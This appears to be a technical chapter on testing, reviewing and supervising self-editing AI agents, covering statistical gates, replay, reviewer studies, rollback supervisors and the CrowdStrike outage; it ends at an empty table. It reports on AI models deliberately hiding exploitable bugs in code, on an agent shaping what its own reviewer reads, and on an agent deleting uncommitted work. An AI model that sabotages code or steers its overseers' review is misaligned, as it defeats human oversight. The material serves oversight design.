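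An agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, even if nobody has changed it. Suppose the firm tests each version on $n = 100$ old tickets, and the true pass rate $p$ is near 50%. If the results of the two runs are independent, the difference between their pass rates has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{100} + \frac{0.25}{100}} \approx 0.071$$

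or about 7 percentage points. Now suppose that an edit truly costs 5 points, and that the gate accepts any version whose measured score falls by no more than 3. The edit passes if luck hides at least 2 of the 5 points. Two points is only 0.28 standard errors, so this happens about 39% of the time. The gate also makes the opposite mistake, rejecting an edit that changes nothing about 34% of the time.

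| Tickets per version | Standard error (points) | An edit that costs 5 points passes | An edit that changes nothing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 39% | 34% |
| 400 | 3.5 | 29% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,400 | 1.2 | 5% | 1% |

At forty tickets a day, 3,400 tickets are 85 days of work, and both versions would have to do all of it before morning.

The firm can do better by comparing the versions ticket by ticket. Many tickets are so easy or so hard that both versions get the same result, and these add no noise to the difference. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the variance of a paired comparison as

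$$\frac{q - \Delta^2}{n}$$

where $q$ is the share of tasks on which exactly one version succeeds and $\Delta$ is the true difference between them. If the versions disagree on 20% of 100 tickets, the standard error is about 4.4 points instead of 7. The edit that costs 5 points still passes about a third of the time.

Measurements on real agents give a similar picture. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, repeatedly evaluated identical agents and found that scores on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, varied with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of up to 4.5 points. By a standard formula, the number of complete runs each version needs is

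$$N \ge 2\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta}}{\Delta}\right)^2 \sigma^2$$

where the two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and depend on how much risk of error the tester will accept. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they add up to about 2.8. With $\sigma = 4.5$, each version then needs 13 complete runs.

Zeng and colleagues also tested how well a selector could choose between two skills after seeing one run of each. They collected 100 candidate skills and measured the quality of each through many runs on 11 tasks. The selector picked the better skill 49.7% of the time, about the same as chance. Language models that read the full records of the runs did no better. The pool did contain useful skills, but the selectors failed to recognise them. Skills in such a pool often differ by only a few points, though, and a gate would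 be much better at spotting an edit that ruins the agent.

Repeated attempts give a bad edit more chances to pass. An agent restored to an older version may write the same bad edit again, as version 2 of the ticket-repair agent might after version 3 failed. If an edit has a 39% chance of passing and the gate tests it afresh on three nights, the chance that it passes at least once is $1 - 0.61^3$, or about 77%. The gate should therefore keep a record of rejected edits and, when one is submitted again, combine the new test results with the earlier ones.

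### Small losses that add up

Suppose ten edits in a row each lower the ticket-repair agent's score by 2 points. Each loss is within the gate's 3-point allowance, but together they total 20 points. Testing on more tickets does not solve this problem, because even a gate that measured every loss perfectly would accept all ten edits.

The remedy is to compare each new version with a fixed early version as well as with the previous one. With the same 3-point allowance and 100 tickets, a version that has lost 10 points since version 1 has about a 16% chance of passing the fixed comparison, and one that has lost 20 has less than a 1% chance. The fixed comparison may still miss the first few losses, but it becomes more reliable as they add up.

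Cost limits have the same weakness. The Infinity Machine allows each new version to cost 1.5 times as much as the one it replaces, so ten accepted edits could multiply the cost by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. An overall spending cap would stop the agent before then, but it might do so in the middle of a ticket.

An early version is also a weak standard once the agent has improved. If version 20 is 15 points better than version 1, later edits can lose all 15 before the comparison with version 1 shows a problem. RRSI, the system that limits how many edits a candidate may bundle, uses the best score so far instead. Xia and colleagues, who developed it, first run the unchanged scaffolding several times to measure how much its score varies by chance, and call this amount $\delta$. If $S^*$ is the best score of any accepted version, a new version must score at least

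$$S^* - \delta$$

In the coding experiment, $\delta$ was 1.7 points. One edit made the agent 13.6% cheaper but lowered its score by 2.8 points, and the rule rejected it.

The best of many scores is probably a lucky one, so this rule is stricter than it looks and will reject some good edits. A firm that already has a working agent can usually accept that. The firm should also rerun the old version each time instead of relying on its stored score, because the model provider or the test machines may have changed since. Xia and colleagues always ran the original and edited scaffoldings in the same period for this reason.

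### Replaying failures and protected cases

A benchmark score adds up the results of all the tasks, so an edit that fixes six tickets and breaks five looks like a small improvement. In replay, the firm checks individual cases by rerunning the tickets that prompted the edit and some protected cases, which are tasks the agent already handles well.

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of such a gate. The agent in the study can edit only its written rules, such as a rule to verify the target path before any destructive action. A separate program scores the agent's work after every turn. If the scores stall or drop, and a closer check confirms that something went wrong, the program stores the session and notifies the agent. The agent then inspects the record and writes a rule to prevent the failure.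 The rule takes effect immediately but provisionally, and it stays only if it passes the gate.

To decide, the gate replays up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected cases, all with the new rule in force. It scores each session between 0 and 1 on several measures, including task completion and the correctness of tool calls. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in measure $j$ on session $i$, and let $t$ be the measure that the rule was meant to improve. The rule stays if

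$$\Delta_{it} \ge 0.05 \ \text{ for at least one failed session } i$$

$$\Delta_{ij} > -0.05 \ \text{ for every replayed session } i \text{ and every measure } j$$

A single loss of 0.05 or more is therefore enough to reject a rule, however well it repairs the failure that prompted it.

Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on four sets of tasks, once with the rule-writing system and once without it. In the 16 runs with the system, agents proposed 2,306 rules. The gate kept 1,244 and rejected 1,062. Replay accounted for 383 of the rejections. In 172 of these, the rule did not repair the failure that prompted it. The other 211 rules (55%) repaired the failure but made a protected case worse.

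Replay also approved 420 rules, so 631 rules in all fixed the failure that had prompted them, and a third of those did damage elsewhere. A gate that checked only whether an edit fixed its own problem would have accepted all 631. This strongly supports replaying protected cases, though the true share of harmful rules could be higher or lower than a third. Replay must have missed some harm, because each test used at most two protected cases, chosen without regard to the rule's subject.

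It may also have rejected some harmless rules. Five sessions scored on four measures produce twenty scores, any of which could fall. If each had a 5% chance of dropping by 0.05 through luck, and the scores were independent, a harmless rule would fail 64% of the time. Scores from the same session are surely related, so the real figure would be lower, but nobody measured how often a second replay would produce the same result.

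When replay was impossible, the gate used a weaker test. It left the rule in force for three more sessions and kept it if the original failure stopped or its rate fell by at least 5 percentage points. This test has no protected cases, so it cannot detect damage to other behavior. The gate used only this test on Terminal-Bench, where replay would have required rebuilding each task's environment, and it rejected no rules in four runs.

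The agents with the system had a higher average task score in all 16 pairs, which is hard to attribute to luck. Most of the differences were small, though, and only two were clearly larger than chance would produce. The score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 with GPT-5.6 Terra on AppWorld, and from 0.669 to 0.701 with Claude Sonnet 5 on a set of retail customer-service tasks.

The study does not establish how much of this improvement came from the gate, because the agents in the comparison group could not write rules at all. The benefit may have come from the rules themselves. Tayebati and colleagues designed, but did not run, an experiment that would compare the gated agent with one whose rules all take effect permanently without a test, under the same later checks.

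One run, with GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, got worse as rules accumulated, although each rule had passed the gate on its own. The agent averaged 13 active rules in the first quarter of the run and 70 in the last, while its advantage over the agent without rules fell from +0.017 to −0.016. The text the model had to process on each turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the agent without rules. The rules may have contradicted one another, or there may have been too many for the model to use well.

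The researchers had detailed figures for only five runs, so one decline of this size could be a coincidence. In another run, the agent kept its advantage throughout as its rules grew from 10 to 47. Still, testing edits one at a time cannot rule out such an effect.

The system's second check replayed all the stored sessions with all the active rules, but it missed the decline. It looked for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single session, and this loss was smaller and spread over many tasks. It also replayed only sessions in which something had originally gone wrong, and a replay may not reproduce the way the agent looks up rules during live work. The decline was visible only because an agent without any rules was doing the same tasks. The ticket-repair firm could make the same comparison by occasionally giving version 1 a sample of current tickets. It should also store some tickets that went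 entirely well, so that its protected cases do not all come from troubled sessions.

Running the tasks cost $177.06 without the system and $211.46 with it. Writing and testing the rules cost another $92.90, which brought the total to 1.72 times the cost without the system. The runs also took 1.7 to 7 times as long, mostly because the agent had to wait for its scores after each turn. A firm that edits and tests overnight would avoid most of that delay.

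Tayebati and colleagues also assume that the agent is not adversarial. The agent could not write to the gate, the scorer or the stored sessions, but they did not try to defend against an agent that worked around these restrictions. Their results are about well-meant edits with unexpected side effects.

### Hidden tasks and edits that suit the test

An agent that edits itself in response to the same test tasks every night will gradually adapt to those tasks. This overfitting can happen even if no edit contains an answer. Xia and colleagues measured it by letting agents improve their scaffolding on 120 legal tasks and then testing the agents on three benchmarks of other office work. They compared RRSI with an unrestricted version of the same search.

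| Scaffolding | Legal tasks used for practice | Average on three unfamiliar benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Unrestricted editing | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

Unrestricted editing scored highest on the practice tasks, but hardly any of its gain carried over to other tasks. It also more than doubled the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. A gate based only on the practice score would have selected it over RRSI's result.

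Two older methods, tested from the same starting point, made such edits. One added 730 words of working instructions that closely followed how the legal tasks were graded. It scored 93.0 on the practice tasks but gained only 0.9 points on the unfamiliar ones. The other accumulated about 8,500 words of procedures, some of them only for marking up changes to a legal document, and scored 1.7 points lower than the original scaffolding on the unfamiliar benchmarks.

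RRSI works against this in several ways besides limiting the number of edits. Before any test, a language model reads the changed lines and rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details of the practice set. RRSI then requires larger gains from edits that make the agent more expensive to run. In the coding experiment, an edit could raise token use by 10%, plus another 25% for each additional passed attempt, but gains small enough to be due to chance did not raise the limit. RRSI also marks parts of the scaffolding for removal if recent edits to them have brought no gain. In the legal experiment, it accepted only 4 of the 32 candidates it evaluated. Most of the four made the agent check its finished files for general faults, such as leaving out a figure from the source documents.

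Small test sets make overfitting worse. Hu and Tang let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored best on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on 600 unseen questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar effect in agents on Terminal-Bench. Scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points during the search, but when the researchers reran the same versions several times, the changes were between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

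Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules for accepting edits: a significance test, a threshold based on earlier trials, and a method that chose a version on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half. None reliably produced better final instructions than keeping the version with the higher score. On a question-sorting task, the significance test ended 7 to 12 points behind because it rejected real improvements. However, the experiments judged only the final result, so missing an improvement counted as much as accepting a harmful edit. For a firm whose agent already works, accepting a harmful edit is usually worse.

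Hu and Tang gave the first and latest versions 64 fresh questions that had played no part in choosing edits. The estimated gain was then right on average, and the typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. Zhang and colleagues test each Self-Harness edit on held-out tasks, which is better than using only the tasks that prompted it. But when the same held-out tasks decide which edits survive round after round, the scaffolding slowly adapts to them as well, so they need to be replaced with fresh ones.

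The ticket-repair firm has a steady supply of new tasks, but the agent reads each day's records before it edits itself. The firm would therefore have to hide some tickets from the agent, for example by withholding the records and notes from every fifth ticket. That gives eight hidden tickets a day, or 64 after eight days. Running version 1 and the current version on those 64 would probably reveal a loss of 20 points but often miss a loss of 5.

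## Review of edits by other models and by people

The gates described so far run the new version and check the results, so they catch a fault only if a test ticket triggers it. Reading the edit can reveal faults that no test ticket triggers. For example, version 4 of the ticket-repair agent kept only the last twenty lines of the test output. Anyone who read that line of code could have asked what happens when the error appears earlier, even without a ticket that had a long error message. A reader who knew the booking software might also have doubted version 5's rule that reports of slow searches are duplicates.

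Reading an edit is better for finding suspicious code than for proving it faulty, so it works best together with a test. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a new way of converting data to cattrs, a Python library. The agent wrote that the new code would still use any conversion functions developers had supplied. A reviewing model checked this by supplying a function that always returned 999. The old code returned 999, but the new code returned 1. Since 1 was a valid conversion of the input, a test that only checked for valid output would have passed.

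### How much reviewers find

The best measurement of how well review catches harmful changes comes from *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Six AI models hid exploitable memory bugs in real maintenance work on 14 widely used software libraries, producing 1,088 working attacks. Three AI agents then reviewed the changes and could run and repair the code. A reviewer got credit only if the attack failed when a separate program retried it on the code left after review. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped 85% of the attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped 88% and GPT-6-Sol stopped 91%.

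Reviewers do worse when they have to look for any kind of fault than when they are told to look for one class of bug, as Yang and colleagues' reviewers were. On the 1,800 review tasks with confirmed bugs in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), agents missed more than 20% of the bugs that people had found. The strongest agent in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) detected about a third of known defects. Luo and colleagues' reviewers made only 23% of the comments in a reference list that a model had written by comparing each change with a known good solution. A firm that reviews self-edits rarely knows what kind of fault to expect, so these results are probably a better guide for it than Yang and colleagues'.

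Few comparable figures exist for people, partly because many benchmarks use human comments as the answer key. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) counts how many of the human reviewers' comments a model reproduces on 350 changes, so the human reviewers would score 100% by definition. People do miss things, though. In 2024 an engineer investigating slow logins happened to find a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool, and the compromised code had already reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions.

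### Who reviews, and who can veto

The least expensive way to review an edit is to ask the model that made it, in the same conversation, but that model is a lenient reviewer. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (*Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026) had models write repairs to real software and then rate them. In a new conversation, a correct repair got a higher rating than an incorrect one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when the model gave its rating later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it gave the rating in the same reply as the repair. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so a firm can avoid most of this bias by starting a new conversation for the review.

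A new conversation does not help with faults that the model cannot recognise at all. For those, a model from another company is more useful. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed. But different models still miss many of the same things. The attacks survived the three reviewers' checks 14.3%, 10.9% and 9.2% of the time. If the misses had been independent, the share that survived all three would have been

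$$0.143 \times 0.109 \times 0.092 \approx 0.0014$$

or one or two attacks out of 1,088. In fact 28 survived, presumably because some bugs are hard for every reviewer.

If any reviewer can veto an edit, each additional reviewer adds false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of good edits, independently of one another, together they reject $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%. Yang and colleagues did not measure false rejections. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) chose a reviewer that finds somewhat fewer bugs but raises fewer false alarms, because engineers bypass a noisy tool. A self-editing agent can tolerate more false alarms, because after a wrong rejection the old version keeps working and the firm loses one night's improvement.

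A veto may also stop more harmful edits than the catch rates show. GPT-6-Sol approved only 21 of the 100 attacks that survived its review. It rejected the other 79 but repaired the wrong code, and the study counted these as misses because the repaired code would go live with the attack still in it. A gate that discards rejected edits would have stopped all 79. But if the agent is allowed to revise its edit and try again, a rejection for the wrong reason only delays the fault. This supports the requirement in *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) that a reviewer who blocks a change must name the actual fault and the evidence for it.

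### What the reviewer sees

Version 4's edit looks harmless by itself. It did damage because the agent relied on the missing lines to find errors, which a reviewer could learn only from code the edit didn't change. Even so, several experiments suggest that a reviewer should not see the whole program at once.

Kumar gave eight models each change with a short summary, and they found between 15% and 31% of the issues that people had raised. All eight did worse when the prompt also included surrounding code and information about tests, although this lengthened the prompt only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens. When Yang and colleagues showed Sonnet 5 only the relevant changes, it caught 90% of 143 attacks. It caught 80% when it saw the same changes within a long project history. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) reports detection rates of 50–60% when reviewers took changes one at a time and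 16–22% when they reviewed a large batch together.

Reviewers do better when they can look up the rest of the code as they need it. Trębacz and colleagues found that a model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole project and run code than when it saw only the change. *AACR-Bench* (2026) also favours agents that search for context themselves over prompts filled by an automatic search, which often retrieves irrelevant code. The ticket-repair firm should therefore have each night's edit reviewed separately by a reviewer that can open any other file.

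The reviewer should also run the code. On one group of attacks, Opus 4.8 caught about 70% when it only read the code and 94% when it ran some. Part of this difference may be because a reviewer that already suspects a fault is more likely to run a test. Reviewers rarely run code unprompted. The best model in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* did so in fewer than 10% of its turns.

The record of how the agent made the edit can help reviewers a little. Luo and colleagues gave reviewers the full record for 339 pieces of work, and the share of expected comments they made rose from 23.0% to 25.9%. Selecting or organising the record raised the share to between 27.1% and 30.4%. But much of the record consists of the agent's own explanations, and reviewing agents sometimes believe misleading descriptions. A reviewer should treat an explanation as a claim to test, as the reviewer in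 the cattrs example did.

### Ouroboros: tying the review to the running code

A review is of little use if the agent can change the text after the reviewers have read it. Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, describe a self-editing agent with a safeguard against this. Ouroboros can rewrite its prompts, tools and core code, and it keeps them in a version-control system, which stores every accepted change as a "commit". A proposed commit goes through five steps:

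1. Scripts check the version number, data boundaries and size limits.
2. The system computes a fingerprint of the proposed change, a short code that will almost certainly differ if even one character of the change differs.
3. A panel of models reviews the change against the agent's constitution, a document of principles that the agent cannot delete or replace. The panel needs a quorum, which is a minimum number of verdicts. With too few, the change cannot get a clean pass.
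4. The system computes the fingerprint again and stops the commit if the two differ. Any new write to the files also cancels the earlier review.
5. The system records the commit, and later tasks run on the changed code.

Without a quorum, a network fault that cut off every reviewer could look the same as a panel with no objections. The fingerprints cover only the text of the change, but an agent's behaviour also depends on settings such as which model it uses. Ouroboros therefore records the model settings and the type of review with each reviewed change.

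The owner decides how strict the review is. In one mode, an additional reviewer examines the whole program, including how its parts affect one another. In the other, only the panel reads the change. The owner can also let the agent edit protected files if the panel approves. Because the review code is in the same repository as the rest of the agent, the panel may then have to judge a change to the review process itself. The Infinity Machine avoids this by keeping its gate where no edit can change it.

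### Hope: 161 days of reviewed self-edits

Hope is an Ouroboros agent that has talked with the public since February 2026 through channels such as chat, voice calls and email, while continuing to edit its own code. People report faults and suggest improvements, and Hope decides which to pursue. For example, when users noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the cause and added a check for duplicates.

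By 6 August, after 161 days, the deployment had recorded 1,522 reviewed attempts at self-edits and 1,085 self-modification commits. If every commit came from one reviewed attempt, the panel blocked about 29% of attempts over the whole period, less than half the recent rate of 63.5%. The panel may have become stricter, or Hope may have begun to attempt harder changes. Either way, the panel clearly doesn't approve everything it receives. But the block rate doesn't measure how many blocked edits were bad or how many accepted edits did harm. Measuring that would require testing a sample of both.

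Hope's deep self-reviews kept failing because the material for them had outgrown the model's context limit. Hope rewrote the code that assembles this material so that it keeps the files most closely connected to the rest of the program. The repair was sensible, but it also let the agent influence what its reviewer reads.

Razzhigaev and colleagues report no recorded episode in which Hope resisted shutdown, but they describe a deletion of nearly all uncommitted work. The deletion triggered an existing rescue mechanism, and an operator then reset the system. The panel reviews only what the agent tries to commit, so it could not have prevented the deletion.

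The researchers acknowledge that Hope is a single lineage, so another agent might behave differently under the same controls. They also note that the reviewing models can share the agent's blind spots, and that one mode skips the whole-program review. Ouroboros scored well on public benchmarks, including 87.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but those runs used frozen copies that could not edit themselves, so the scores are not evidence about the panel.

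### How much a person would have to read

Hope made 1,522 attempts in 161 days, or between nine and ten a day. If a person needed fifteen minutes for each, reading them all would take about two hours and twenty minutes every day, including weekends. Reviewing ten such agents would take about four full-time people. If people read only the commits the panel accepts, they would read about seven a day for each agent.

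People tend to review changes less carefully as the volume grows. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, both for changes with signs of AI use and for those without. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes without such signs, but fewer than 30% of changes from accounts that merged at least 300 in a quarter. Hope makes about 600 commits in a quarter. According to *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), defects introduced by AI last longer and spread to more files where human review is shallow.

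*The End of Code Review* (2026) concludes that models should replace human inspection. A model does not become less careful as it works, which is a real advantage. It can also hold the full file, the tests and the project history in view, but the experiments with larger prompts and longer histories cast doubt on the benefit of this. Bodkin and colleagues disagree with the paper's conclusion, arguing that approval by people who do not understand the code is meaningless but that model review is not yet an adequate substitute. The shared misses in Yang and colleagues' experiment favour keeping some human reading, provided that people have time to do it well.

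OpenAI has measured how much human review a model can take over, though for an agent's actions rather than edits to its code. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that 720 of a typical 10,000 actions would once have needed a person's approval. A separate model approved 713 of these and denied seven, and only three of the denials led the agent to stop and ask the user. In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The researchers warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security or protect against a model that hides its intentions.

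A firm can also choose which edits people read:

| Selection | What a person reads | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| By risk | Edits to sensitive parts, such as permissions, shared notes or outgoing email | Edits that could do lasting harm | Harm from parts that seemed safe |
| By size | Edits that change many lines or files | Faults in large, mixed changes, which models review less well | Small edits with large effects, such as version 4 |
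| By unusual gain | Edits that raise the score suspiciously far | Score gaming | Faults that leave the score unchanged or lower it |
| By sample | A random share of all edits | A general rise in bad edits | Most individual bad edits |

Choosing which edits a person reviews by their risk has the most practical evidence behind it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. A statistical model estimates how likely each change is to cause trouble. In the paper's example, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10% of Hope's attempts were flagged, a person would read about one a day.

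By default, only the safest 20% of changes written by an AI tool at Meta can go live without human review. This limit rises to 50% for approved tasks with a strong safety record. A task must have caused no incident in the previous 60 days, and only a limited number of its changes can go live automatically each day. Approved changes then wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them.

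Changes that Meta's system reviewed were later reversed a third as often as other changes and had one-fiftieth the incident rate. But the system accepts only changes that look safe, so these figures do not establish that it reviews better than people do. Meta can also estimate risk from its enormous history of incidents. A firm with one agent, without that history, would have to start with a simple list of sensitive files.

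Random samples can check whether such a list works. If a share $p$ of edits is bad and a person reads $n$ of them at random, the chance of reading at least one bad edit is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Bodkin and colleagues use this calculation to plan audits in which staff must explain their work, but it also applies to self-edits. If 5% of edits are bad, a person has to read 45 for a 90% chance of finding at least one. Reading one a day, that takes six and a half weeks, and many bad edits could go live in the meantime. Sampling is therefore most useful alongside selection by risk, as a check on the edits that the risk rule lets through. The ticket-repair firm does not yet need either, because its agent produces only one new version a night and an engineer can read the edit before the first ticket of the morning.

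## Running a new version under a supervisor

A version that has passed its tests and its review can still fail when it starts real work. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-editing agent whose new versions first rerun old failures in isolated containers, each with a complete copy of the program. The containers hold no saved user data and receive no live messages, so a version that passes there can still break in service. The first hours or days of service should therefore be a further test, in which a supervisor gives the new version a little work and can take it back.

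### Activation step by step

Suppose version 7 of the ticket-repair agent works well, and version 8 has just passed the gate.

1. **Start.** The supervisor starts version 8 in its own folder while version 7 keeps working. Version 8 gets a copy of the notes file, so it cannot spoil the notes that version 7 reads.
2. **Wait.** Version 8 must report that it is ready within two minutes, or the supervisor stops it.
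3. **Shadow work.** Version 8 works on copies of a few tickets that version 7 is also handling. Nobody uses its repairs, and its emails go to a stand-in mail server.
4. **Limited live work.** Version 8 takes one real ticket in four.
5. **Decision.** If the trial ends without a detected fault, the supervisor promotes version 8 by recording it as the current version and sending it every ticket. Otherwise it stops version 8 and returns the work to version 7, the last known good version.

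From the first step, the supervisor monitors heartbeats (short, regular signals that a program is still running), errors, spending and the result of each ticket.

Shadow work is safe but roughly doubles the cost, and it can't show how customers would respond to the new version's emails. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) uses it to replace the trained models inside agents that run on home and factory devices. A new model receives the same inputs as the old one, but nothing acts on its output until the new model meets conditions such as running for a minimum number of days.

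The supervisor must return to version 7 even if the trial stops partway. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a paper on updating robots and similar agents, warns that a naive program marks a crashed trial as failed but leaves the provisional version active.

Some agents can't run as two copies. The agent in MOSS has a single set of conversations, memories and passwords, and splitting its users between two versions would mean splitting or moving that data. MOSS therefore replaces the old version in place, once the user agrees. A supervisor outside the container restarts it with the new version and runs four health checks every five seconds, for up to 90 seconds. Unless the new version passes three times in a row, the supervisor restores the last known good version, which is named in a separate record.

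Three passes can take as little as ten seconds, which is long enough to find out whether the new version starts, but not whether it works well. One check requires a heartbeat no more than 30 seconds old, so a program that sent one heartbeat and then froze could pass that check all three times, though the other checks might catch it.

### Time limits and restarts

A heartbeat shows only that the part of the program sending it is still running. If the ticket-repair agent sends heartbeats from a separate thread, they continue while the main loop waits for a tool that never returns. The supervisor therefore needs a limit on the time since the agent last completed a step, and another on the total time spent on the ticket. The firm can set both limits from its records, for example at twice the time the slowest successful tickets took.

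When a version crashes, the supervisor has to choose between restarting it and falling back. Erlang's supervisors decide using two numbers, an intensity and a period, and stop restarting the process if more restarts than the intensity occur within the period. The intensity determines how large a burst of crashes the supervisor tolerates. The two numbers together determine how fast a broken process can keep restarting without exceeding the limit. With an intensity of 10 and a period of one second, it can restart ten times a second indefinitely.

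Erlang's default limit of one restart in five seconds would not work for the ticket-repair agent, which handles forty tickets in an eight-hour day, or one every twelve minutes. If the agent crashed on every ticket and each restart moved on to the next one, the crashes would be too far apart to exceed the limit. A better setting would allow two restarts in any two hours, the time it takes to handle about ten tickets, and trigger a fallback on the third crash. A version that crashes on half its tickets would then have a 95% chance of triggering the fallback within its first ten. Network faults that crash the agent on 1% of tickets would trigger it in only about one in 9,000 stretches of ten tickets.

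If version 7 then crashes as well, the edit is probably not the cause. The mail server may be down, for instance. Kasnesis and colleagues designed their supervisor for such cases. It keeps restarting a crashing agent indefinitely, waiting longer each time, up to an hour, because most outages end and a retired agent would stay down until somebody noticed. If an agent's code fails to compile, their monitor reports the failure to the user instead of restarting the agent.

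The firm can combine the two policies by having the supervisor restart version 8 up to twice, fall back once to version 7, and then restart version 7 at growing intervals while an engineer investigates. The supervisor should not fall back through every stored version. Erlang's documentation warns that limits multiply across levels of supervision, so ten restarts at each of two levels allow a hundred. Similarly, starting each of twenty stored versions three times would make sixty starts, and each could leave a ticket half-finished.

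### How long a trial should last

The length of a trial depends on how rare a fault the firm wants to catch. If a fault affects one ticket in ten, the chance that a trial of $n$ tickets never meets it is

$$0.9^n$$

This is 59% for five tickets and 35% for ten, and it first falls below 5% at 29. Version 8 gets ten live tickets a day, so its trial would last three days.

But the agent edits itself every night, so versions 9 and 10 would be ready before version 8 finished its trial. If the agent builds version 9 on version 8, and version 8 then fails its trial, the firm has to discard both. It is simpler to let the agent edit only when no trial is running, which means about two new versions a week instead of seven.

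Even three days is too short to catch some faults. A trial of that length would have missed version 4's bad repairs, because customers may take a week or more to reopen a ticket. Thirty tickets are also too few to measure a small difference in quality, for the same reasons that made the gate's scores unreliable. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) treats the test before activation and the limited trial as separate requirements, because a trial cannot repair an invalid statistical comparison. After promotion, the supervisor should keep counting reopened tickets and keep version 7 ready to start.

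### Why the agent must not supervise itself

If the agent monitors its own health and restores older versions itself, a bad edit could break the repair code along with the rest of the agent. This brings back the fate-sharing that Krentsel and colleagues describe. Even a healthy agent can't carry out the whole replacement because, as Cai and colleagues point out, a program that has exited cannot start its successor.

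A failed update in July 2024 showed what happens when a repair depends on the broken part. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, it sent computers a new file of detection rules. One rule used a 21st input field, but the program that applied the rules received only 20 inputs. When the program tried to read the 21st, Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. The program that validated new rules wrongly assumed there would be 21 inputs.

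CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million devices had been affected by then. Many of them crashed each time they started, before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised users to restart, since the download might finish before the next crash, and preferably to use a wired connection, which comes up sooner than Wi-Fi. If that failed, somebody had to repair the computer by hand, and an encrypted disk might also need a recovery key. Getting about 99% of the affected software back online took until 29 July.

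Windows now has a separate way to make such repairs, which Microsoft presents as part of its response to the outage. Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* describes how a computer that repeatedly fails to start can load a small recovery system instead of Windows, which then connects to the network, looks for a repair and installs it.

The ticket-repair firm needs the same separation. Its supervisor must hold its own copy of version 7 and be able to start it without loading anything that version 8 wrote. If the agent reads its notes before checking for a recall notice, and a malformed note crashes it, it will never reach the notice. The supervisor may crash too, so the operating system should restart it. Kasnesis and colleagues do this on remote devices, where the system's service manager starts their software together with a watchdog timer, which triggers a restart if a program stops responding.

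CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The rules file skipped these precautions because it was configuration data, not code. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for rules, with a waiting period at each stage. A self-editing agent's prompts and notes are the equivalent of that rules file. The false rule in version 5 was a line of text in the notes file, but it caused the agent to close eleven tickets, so such edits need a trial as much as new code does.

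### Loom: a small supervisor

Loom is an experimental self-editing agent by a developer who writes as lispmeister. *The Prime and the Lab* (lispmeister, 2026) describes its three parts. Prime is the working agent. The Lab is a second agent that makes each change to a copy of Prime's code inside a separate virtual machine. The Supervisor is a program on the host computer that creates and destroys these machines and keeps all the versions. When the Lab finishes, Prime tests the result and tells the Supervisor to promote it or roll back.

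The Supervisor does not evaluate the work, so it can stay small. In *First Light*, lispmeister calls it "plumbing, not policy". It still had two timing faults. The Lab had five minutes for its work, later ten, but the clock started when the Supervisor requested the virtual machine, so start-up used some of that time. The Supervisor also checked only once whether a Lab was running, and treated a Lab that was still starting as failed.

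After these repairs, Loom handled trivial tasks reliably and passed 142 tests. *It Rewrote Itself* (lispmeister, 2026) lists six more faults that appeared once lispmeister let Loom choose and carry out real changes to its own code.

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
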